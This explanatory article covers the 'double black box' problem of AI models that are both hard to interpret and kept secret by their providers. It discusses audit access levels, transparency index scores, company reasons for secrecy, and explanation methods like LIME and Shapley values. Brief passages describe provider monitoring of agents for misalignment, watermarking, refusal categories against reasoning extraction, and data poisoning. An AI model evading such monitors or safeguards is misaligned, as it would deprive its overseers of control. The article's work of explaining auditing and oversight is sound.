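# The double black box problem: AI models that are hard to interpret and closed to inspection

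## What is the double black box problem?

The double black box problem is the difficulty of understanding and checking an AI model that is opaque for both technical and commercial reasons. Engineers use "black box" for a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. A large language model is a black box because it computes its answers with billions of numbers that no person chose, and even engineers who have all its files usually cannot say why a given input led to a given output. The companies that run the most capable models put a second black box around the first by selling the models as online services and keeping the files, the training data and much of the design private.

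The inner box is model opacity, the difficulty of understanding a trained network's computation even with full access to the network. The outer box is provider secrecy, where the company that runs a model withholds its weights, data, design or training details. The company could end this secrecy by publishing its files, but the model would still be opaque, and nobody yet knows how to solve that problem.

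### How a language model works

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a language model in the standard way, as a system that computes a probability distribution over possible next words. In practice, the model works with tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The developer chooses a fixed vocabulary of tokens and converts a very large body of text into token sequences.

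The model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless, and training improves the predictions by repeating one cycle on new text. The network receives a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if p is 0.5 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The program works backwards through the chain to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight w changes. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the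 step.

The developer then usually fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on narrower material such as sample conversations and human ratings of answers, to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. People choose the network's layout, data and training procedure, and the training cycle determines the rest. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network at any stage.

When the finished model produces text, its weights stay fixed. Each token of the user's message becomes a list of numbers, and the network's layers transform these lists in turn. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input. The last layer yields a score z for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. The software picks a token, usually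 with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

Most people use a model only through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to the company's servers and receive the output. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only in these ways. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, though its training data may be secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

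### Two kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article "How the machine 'thinks'" distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of most people who meet an algorithm, and a mismatch between the way machine learning works at scale and the way humans reason. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone uses nearly the same division in a June 2026 essay, *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, and pairs each form with a remedy. Illiteracy calls for expert interpreters, secrecy for someone to ask whether the reasons for it hold up, and technical complexity for whatever partial disclosure remains possible. The double black box concerns secrecy and complexity. It leaves out illiteracy, which matters a great deal to a defendant or a patient, because an expert witness can address it.

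Model opacity has two parts, inference opacity and training opacity. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It has training opacity when they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. Suppose a model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. If the model has inference opacity, nobody can point to the steps in the computation that produced the year. If it also has training opacity, nobody can say which documents shaped the weights so that those steps occur.

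Inference opacity and training opacity also have different causes. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to size, because a model has more weights than human short-term memory can hold. Training opacity arises because learning is sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples. An engineer who has the complete training set but no record of the order therefore lacks part of the explanation.

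Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguished complexity from secrecy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She defined a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that is proprietary. Some models are both and others are neither, so there are four cases.

| | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
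| **People can follow the computation** | A published scoring rule, such as the Public Safety Assessment | A secret but possibly simple risk score, such as COMPAS |
| **People cannot follow the computation** | A fully open language model, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo | A commercial frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude |

The Public Safety Assessment helps American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses nine factors, such as age at the current arrest and earlier failures to appear in court, to predict three outcomes, including another failure to appear, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The foundation behind the tool has published all the factors and their weights, according to Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs*. A defence lawyer can therefore recalculate a score on paper, and people who think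 the rule is unfair can see exactly what it is.

COMPAS, another American risk score, estimates whether a defendant will commit a further crime. Its maker, Northpointe, collects 137 variables by questionnaire and condenses them into subscales such as "history of violence". According to the company's documentation, the score is a weighted sum of the subscales and two age variables, but the company does not publish the weights. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to recover part of the formula from court records in Broward County, Florida. They found that the lowest score at each age fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 per year until 50 and by 0.021 after that, whereas under the documented formula it should have fallen at a constant rate. The news organisation ProPublica had earlier accused COMPAS of racial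 bias, based on an analysis that assumed the effect of age was linear. If the reconstruction is correct, that analysis does not support its conclusion. But Rudin and colleagues could only partly check their assumptions about the data, and they could not confirm the result because only the designers have the true formula.

COMPAS may be a simple model. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does. This suggests that predicting reoffending this accurately doesn't require a complex model, but the company may have built one anyway.

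The bottom row of the table shows the reverse situation. Anyone can download OLMo, read its training text and print every multiplication behind a given answer, but a reader couldn't tell from the printout why the model gave that answer. For a commercial frontier model, outsiders can't get even the printout.

### How the two compound

Each kind of opacity makes the other harder to remove. Research that might reduce model opacity needs access to the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain a model's behaviour by analysing its weights and activations, which cannot be done with only the text an API returns. Provider secrecy therefore limits this work on the most capable models to the provider's own staff and the people they invite. Everyone else has to study open models and hope the findings carry over.

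Disclosure alone would not produce an explanation either. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains that many deep networks learn representations of abstract properties of their environment, and that these do not map neatly onto individual weights. Explaining the system's behaviour requires knowing the representations, but the published file contains only the weights. A law that forced companies to publish their weights would therefore give researchers material to study, but would be of almost no direct use to the people the system affects.

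The combination also makes a company's statements about its own model hard to check. Many published studies of the COMPAS score missed an apparent error in its documentation, even though COMPAS is just a sum if that documentation is roughly right. A company that explains its language model's behavior may be hiding something, or it may be honestly mistaken, because its own engineers also find the model hard to interpret. If the company gives no explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it is unwilling or unable to give one.

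Outside researchers may not even know what they need to explain. A closed service often combines the language model with other software, such as a calculator, and users see only the combined output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls this a credit assignment problem, because if the service does well at arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the calculator is responsible. Some APIs let users adjust how the software picks tokens, but as of March 2026 those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer fully repeatable output. With an open-weight model, a researcher can run the network without the other software and find out whether it can do the arithmetic itself.

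Rudin adds that a company that wants to keep its proprietary model secret has a reason to make it complicated, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one. This is plausible for risk scores, but it probably explains little about language models, which developers make large because large models perform better.

### Four kinds of access

Outsiders can have partial access to an AI model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access and list the techniques that each allows.

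Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs to a model and see its outputs. They can ask test questions and try to provoke bad behaviour, by hand or by automated trial and error, but the model remains hard to interpret and closed to inspection. Most outside evaluators get this kind of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities or a selection of activations. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities can distinguish an answer the model gave with probability 0.99 from one it gave with probability 0.4. The evaluator can also use the log-probabilities to guide a search for inputs that make the model fail. Grey-box access opens the outer box only slightly, and providers decide how much information to share.

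White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune it. This removes the outer box for the network itself. The inner box remains, but people can try to open it with interpretability methods, gradient-based attacks, and fine-tuning to bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto" version, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the company's machines but cannot copy the weights.

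Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built the model and how they use it, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results. It opens the part of the outer box that white-box access leaves shut, and it is the only kind of access that bears directly on training opacity. It does not include the model itself, so a person with only this access could read every training document but could not send the model a question. Whether the richer kinds of access change what auditors find is a separate, empirical question.

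### Where the phrase comes from

The best-known use of "double black box" has a different outer box, government secrecy. Ashley Deeks, an American scholar of national security law, made the phrase the title of a 2025 book and set out the idea in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. In Deeks's account, classification already makes it hard for Congress and the courts to oversee military and intelligence decisions, and when agencies build opaque AI into those decisions, even the officials who make them cannot fully understand how they were reached. Patel's (2025) review of the book, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, cites Deeks's remark that technology firms make the problem worse, partly because they may resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government. In a classified system built on a closed model, the company's secrecy would then add a third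 layer.

The idea of pairing two black boxes is older than the book. Liu, Lin and Chen wrote of a "legal black box" and a "technical black box" in a 2019 law article on governments' use of algorithms. In the commercial sense, the outer box is a company's secrecy about its own product, and this usage has no single known origin.

### Does "black box" overstate what is unknown?

Some writers, including the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, think the black box metaphor does harm. In *The Black Box Myth*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2025) writes that people do know how language models work: the models associate words in a vast mathematical space and continue a prompt with text that fits it. It remains unclear how particular correlations arose from the training data. Salvaggio argues that companies profit from blurring this difference, because mystery makes a product seem more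 powerful and draws attention away from ordinary decisions about data, hidden instructions and filters. "That’s not a black box. It’s just a policy decision," Salvaggio writes of the rules that companies set for their models and do not publish.

A fully open model is a fair place to test this, since nothing about it is secret. Anyone can read the code and confirm that it does what the textbooks describe. But that general description is the same for every answer the model gives, so it cannot explain why the model got the bridge's opening year wrong and the next bridge's right. Salvaggio grants that nobody knows how the networks process "all that math". *Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, an AI3SD talk in the University of Southampton's archive, points out that designers have complete access to the mechanisms of the networks they build, so it is unclear what they mean by calling the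 networks inexplicable. They mean that they have the mechanism only as a list of weights, not in terms a person could reason with.

The inner box is real, so the objection is stronger as a criticism of blaming that box for everything. Cofone gives the example of nH Predict, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, about 90% of appeals succeeded, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. The company could have disclosed these figures without publishing any code, but it fought disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it to produce internal documents in March 2026.

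The 90% success rate on appeal was reason enough to investigate the denials, and nobody needed to understand the model to see that. It does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong, because few people appealed and those with strong cases are more likely to do so. Nor could a patient learn from these figures why the tool predicted 14 days for her and not 30.

The example also makes disclosure look a little more effective than it usually is. nH Predict did one job, so a few rates could describe how well it did it. A general-purpose language model writes contracts, code and medical advice, and no single error rate covers all of these, so outsiders have to test each use separately. For many purposes, people can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings, a view that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses. But a reliability test on a closed model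 depends on facts that the provider holds, such as whether the model saw the test questions during training.

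## What do AI companies withhold, and why?

Companies that run closed models withhold much of what happens to a request on their servers and most of what went into building the model. They give several reasons, each of which applies to only part of this information.

### The path of a request

When a customer asks a question in a travel company's app built on a closed model, the app sends the provider the model's name, the question, a limit on the answer's length and usually a system prompt. A system prompt is a block of instructions that precedes the question in the model's input. The travel company writes it, and the customer doesn't see it. In a provider's own chat app, the provider writes the system prompt, and some providers publish theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) credited Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs with disclosing the default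 system prompt of at least one product.

A provider can refuse a request before the model produces any text, or cut off an answer partway. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention both and name some refusal categories, including "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction". The last seems to cover attempts to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning.

If the request passes, software sends it to a model, which may not be the one the customer expects. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a program called a router chose between a quick model and a slower one for each message in ChatGPT. API customers name the model they want, but the model behind some names changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four updates between June and November 2026 to "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently offers its subscribers. Anthropic's API reference page,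 *Create a Message*, describes how customers can choose to have a refused request retried on substitute models. The response then has fields for the names of the models that ran. Such fallbacks also affect published test scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its scores for two leading closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks.

The model may then write reasoning text before its answer. Claude Haiku 5.5's API omits this text unless the customer asks for a summary, but still counts its tokens. The software picks each token of the answer by a procedure that the customer can sometimes adjust, and further checks can follow. OpenAI monitors some agent work on GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. Anthropic adds a hidden statistical watermark to the text of some models.

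The travel company receives the answer, the model's name, the reason the text ended and the number of input and output tokens. It does not receive the network's scores for each token, the activations or the complete reasoning text. It also can't tell whether the provider ran a compressed version of the model, with its weights rounded to save memory, unless the provider discloses this.

Faults in the surrounding software can therefore look like faults in the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug in how its software encoded images for both. The company advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had tested the models on images in those three days had partly measured the bug, and could not have discovered this on their own.

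### Log-probabilities and sampling controls

An API's log-probabilities and sampling controls are especially important to researchers. The main sampling control is temperature, T, which sets how often the software picks unlikely tokens. The software divides every token's score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1, the more likely token has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, which makes answers easier to repeat. Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

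Without log-probabilities, an outsider has to estimate a token's probability by sampling the model repeatedly. If the model gives a particular wrong token a probability of 0.01, a single response with log-probabilities can show that number, but sampling takes about 9,900 requests to reduce the standard error of the estimate to 0.001.

Both features are disappearing from the leading models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no log-probabilities. Support had already varied between models for some time. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5.1 still returned some log-probabilities, while other GPT-5 models returned an error saying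 that reasoning models do not support them.

Anthropic's reference page lists no setting for log-probabilities. The company has also narrowed its sampling controls in steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, accepted temperature or top-p but not both. On the later Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k produces an error, and it can also produce one on Claude Haiku 5.5. Google offered more in 2025, when the reference for its Gemini API listed all three controls and an option to return log-probabilities, though support varied by model.

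OpenAI gives no reason for the change in its entry on GPT-6 Astra. Watermarking may partly explain Anthropic's change. Anthropic says text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the customer has changed temperature, top-p or top-k. This suggests that the watermark depends on how the software picks tokens. If so, a company that wants to watermark all its output has a reason to remove these controls for all customers.

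### How disclosure shrank

OpenAI's publications show how quickly the custom changed. In 2019 the company held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and then published the weights. It never published the weights of GPT-3, but its 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described the model in detail. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 96 layers, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web. The paper also reported how much of the test material had appeared in the training data. The API that OpenAI opened that year could return log-probabilities.

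The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 contained many test results and a long discussion of risks, but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training data and training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". That October, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University cited OpenAI as an example of how the field was becoming less transparent, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

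### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index that Bommasani and his colleagues launched is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose. It covers developers of foundation models, large models that many products are built on. The latest edition came out in December 2025.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover the data, labour, computing power and methods behind the company's main model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model, what rules apply and what effects it has.

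The team contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report on its own practices. Seven agreed. The team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with an AI agent searching alongside the human researchers. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

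A company earns a point by making a sufficiently specific statement, even if no outsider has checked it. It can also earn some points by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the first report | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 | +16 |
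| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 | New |
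| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 | New |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the 13 companies it covers were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the resulting effects on society. The average company earned 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of its training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight companies earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, which cover how a model is built. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. None of the 13 disclosed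 how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models, though OpenAI had done so for GPT-3 five years earlier.

Companies disclosed far more about their rules, earning 69% of the points on acceptable-use policies and 75% on safeguards for the businesses and developers who build on their models. These disclosures help a customer decide whether she may use a model for a given task, but she can learn little from them about why the model behaves as it does.

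Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all let people download their models, but all three finished in the bottom half. In a 2026 comparison of sixteen notable open releases, Mozilla found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

### Did transparency really fall?

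The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025, but the 17-point fall overstates the decline because the 2024 and 2025 averages cover different companies.

The nine companies in both editions of the index saw their average fall by five or six points, about a third of the overall drop, to 49.2. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by another 8.5 points. The rest of the drop occurred because the companies that left the index after 2024 had scored higher, on average, than those that stayed.

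Even the five or six points are hard to interpret, because the team rewrote most of the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 were modified, merged or split versions of old ones, and 55 were new. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Nobody scored the same companies on both lists, so it is unclear exactly how much of the fall the new indicators caused. IBM and Writer both improved a great deal despite the changes.

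The way the team gathered information also changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Reports written by the index team earned about half as many points on average, partly because a company can reveal things in its own report that no outsider could find. So at least two things besides the new indicators lowered Mistral's score from 55 to 18. It stopped taking part, and its main model was now closed. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of growing secrecy. Meta still wrote its own report, but it published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped disclosing several things it had disclosed for Llama 2.

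Some companies also disclosed less than they had before on the same question. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute supplier in 2024 but named nobody a year later. Meta used to state the type and number of its training chips, but now states only the type and the total hours of use. Wan and colleagues present these as examples and do not count how often such losses occurred. The index is good evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 and that some large developers had cut back, but it is weaker evidence of a decline across the industry. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the 2025 average was still four points above that of 2023.

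### The reasons companies give

Most of the companies' explanations are brief. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic responded that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 indicators. Google acknowledged the same for 30 and sometimes gave a reason specific to the indicator.

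Google gives the most detailed argument about competition. It declined to state its training compute, arguing that rivals could combine that number with others, such as the number of weights, to work out its approach. The arithmetic supports this. For a standard language model, training takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these numbers can estimate the third. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives 3.15 × 10²³, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ reported in OpenAI's paper.

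But this argument supports withholding only two of the three numbers. A company that published only C would reveal the product of N and D, which many different designs would fit. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies know their training compute and could publish it immediately. She quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promising the public more openness. IBM and Writer already publish these figures and their training costs, which IBM puts at about $10 million for an 8-billion-weight version of Granite 3. Their example is less persuasive because neither company is racing to build the most capable model. Developers disclose the least about training compute for the models that probably used the most.

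The argument from theft and misuse is strongest for the weights. A company that publishes them cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Secrecy may only delay misuse, since Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. But that delay could matter a great deal if a new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, because defenders can use the time to fix their software.

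Security is a weaker reason for withholding documents. Google cites the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker who knows a company's data sources plants harmful text in them. But attackers can already guess that companies train on popular websites, and a broad summary of the data, published after training, would add little to that guess. Google and Anthropic both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet they describe how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point Wan and colleagues award for it. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that such disclosures do little harm to security.

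Another worry is that a rival will copy the model through its outputs. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Log-probabilities make each answer more useful because they show how the original model ranked the alternatives at each step, as well as the token it chose. Reasoning text also helps by showing intermediate steps that the rival's model can learn to imitate. This would explain why Anthropic has a refusal category for extracting reasoning and why it ties the hidden reasoning of some models to the customer's account.

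These restrictions also harm honest users. A rival can still train on the ordinary answers, which the company has to sell to stay in business, but a researcher who wants to measure a model's confidence has no equally good substitute for log-probabilities. Providers have a separate reason to limit what they return, because outsiders can sometimes recover details of a model's design from its outputs. Fear of distillation is not a reason to hide where the training data came from.

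Copyright probably explains much of the secrecy about data, though the companies do not say so. Wan and colleagues infer this from the lawsuits against developers, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A company that lists the books it used may give their authors evidence against it. That is a sensible reason for a company to keep quiet, but a poor one for the public to accept, since authors can't enforce their rights if they don't know that a company used their work. The secrecy is incomplete, because courts can order disclosure in a lawsuit and the European Union now requires a public summary of training data. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from disclosing risks, since reporting a danger in a product makes it easier for someone harmed by it to sue.

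Some companies withhold information for more mundane reasons. One told the index team that it was too busy to write a report. Another considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell mainly to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it. If so, many companies withhold information partly because few of their customers ask for it.

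### Secrecy towards vetted evaluators

Most of these are reasons not to publish information. They are much weaker reasons to withhold it from an external evaluator whom the company has vetted and who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Such an evaluator can see the number of weights without telling a competitor, and can study log-probabilities without training a rival model. Companies can guard against theft by having the evaluator work on the company's machines, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access.

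Each additional person with deep access could leak information or have their account broken into, and confidentiality agreements do not stop hackers. Deep access may also increase a company's legal exposure, because an evaluator who finds pirated books in the training data could become a witness. A company worried about this has a reason to withhold its data even from trustworthy evaluators, though it might still give them the model.

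IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that gives outside parties such as auditors access to its training data, according to Stanford HAI. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) name the outside parties they hire to assess risks, but only Amazon and IBM disclose whether they give anyone special access to their models and roughly how many users have it.

The leading AI companies already have ways to vet people. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification programmes, and OpenAI requires separate approval for models that specialise in biology or in attacking computer systems. Approval lets customers use these more dangerous models, but not examine their weights or training data.

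## Which explanation methods work through an API?

Several explanation methods work through an API because they only require changing the prompt and seeing how the answer changes. Others read or alter numbers inside the network, so they require open weights or deeper access from the provider.

A loan decision can illustrate most of these methods. Suppose a bank asks a closed model about an application, and the model answers "approve" or "decline". The application contains three phrases: "has a permanent job" (A), "has never missed a payment" (B) and "prefers to be contacted by email" (C). An auditor sends the model every combination of the phrases and measures the chance of "approve" for each.

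| Phrases in the prompt | Chance of "approve" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.30 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

### Removing parts of the prompt

The simplest method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, removes one phrase at a time from the full prompt. If f(S) is the chance of "approve" when the prompt contains the set of phrases S, then a phrase's score is f(all phrases) minus f(all phrases except that one). Phrase A scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, B scores 0.30 and C scores 0.

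These scores add up to 0.80, but the three phrases together raise the chance of approval by only 0.60. The totals differ because A and B reinforce each other. A alone adds 0.30 and B alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60. Removing either phrase loses the extra 0.20, so leave-one-out counts it twice. Leave-one-out undercounts when two phrases give the model the same information, because removing just one may change nothing, and both then score zero.

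The auditor also has to decide how to remove words from the input. Deleting them can leave text unlike anything the model normally receives. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called ReAgent, which instead replaces each token with plausible alternatives.

The choice between deleting and replacing words can reverse the verdict on an explanation, as Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found in *ICE*. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equally many words. When a Llama 3.2 model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the top-ranked words beat the random ones 86.4% of the time if the rest were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time, worse than chance, if the rest were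 replaced with words from other examples. For a Qwen model on the same task, both figures were about 77%, which is much better evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Removal also works badly when a model has already learned the answer in training. If someone gives a model an article about France and asks for the country's capital, the model will probably answer "Paris" with or without the article, so the test can't show whether it used the article when it had it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this problem and adds that unnatural text can cause unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal.

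### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one prompt. The software creates many variants of the prompt by removing random parts, and records the model's output for each. It describes variant k by a list z_k, with a 1 for each part that remains and a 0 for each part that is missing. It then chooses an intercept w₀ and a list of coefficients w to minimise

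Σ π(z_k) × (w₀ + w·z_k − f(z_k))²

where π(z_k) is a weight that is usually larger for variants close to the original. The coefficients are the explanation.

If LIME used all eight loan prompts with equal weight, it would produce the formula 0.15 + 0.40A + 0.20B + 0C. This formula is wrong by 0.05 for every prompt, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent two phrases that reinforce each other, but it still accounts for about 95% of the variation in the table. If LIME used only the full prompt and the three prompts that lack one phrase, the coefficients would be 0.50, 0.30 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out scores. A user can therefore get a different explanation of the same model by changing a setting.

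LIME needs many API calls for each explanation. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 variants of the input per explanation and estimated that explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o would cost more than $100.

The method also needs a number to predict, which is a problem when the model outputs a summary or a paragraph. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) solved this by scoring how similar each new output is to the original, which requires only the text. They compared these explanations with ones based on log-probabilities, using a small summarisation model that provided both text and log-probabilities. The explanations based on log-probabilities performed best across different automatic tests, and the researchers recommend them where they are available. But significantly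 more of the 88 machine-learning practitioners who were shown examples thought the text-based explanations were more faithful. The practitioners could judge only how convincing the explanations looked. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and its overlap with the words people marked as important.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to a prompt, the method treats phrases as the players and the change in the model's output as the winnings. The share of phrase i is

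φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of phrases, |S| is the number of phrases in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This is the same as adding the phrases to the prompt in every possible order and averaging how much the output rises when phrase i arrives.

For phrase A there are four such sets. The empty set has a weight of 1/3, B alone and C alone have 1/6 each, and B with C has 1/3. The calculation is

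φ_A = 1/3 × (0.50 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.80 − 0.30) + 1/6 × (0.50 − 0.20) + 1/3 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.40

The same calculation gives 0.20 for B and 0 for C. The shares add up to 0.60, the difference between the full prompt and the empty one, because the method divides the extra 0.20 equally between A and B.

The formula also guarantees that two phrases with identical effects get identical shares, and that a phrase that never changes the output gets a share of zero. Random output weakens these guarantees. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that the shares may not add up to the total if the software queries the model again each time the formula reuses a set of phrases. The formula adds f(S) in one place and subtracts it in another, and two random answers may not cancel. Storing and reusing each answer restores the guarantee, but makes the model look less random than it is.

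Even exact shares describe only how the output depends on the prompt. One network might estimate the risk of default from the applicant's job and payment record. Another might treat a permanent job as a sign that the applicant is a citizen, and favour citizens. Both could produce the same eight numbers, and so the same shares, although only the second discriminates. C's share of 0 also does not prove that the network ignores C, since the phrase might have two internal effects that cancel out. The auditor could send new prompts that mention citizenship, but many different computations will always fit any finite set of results.

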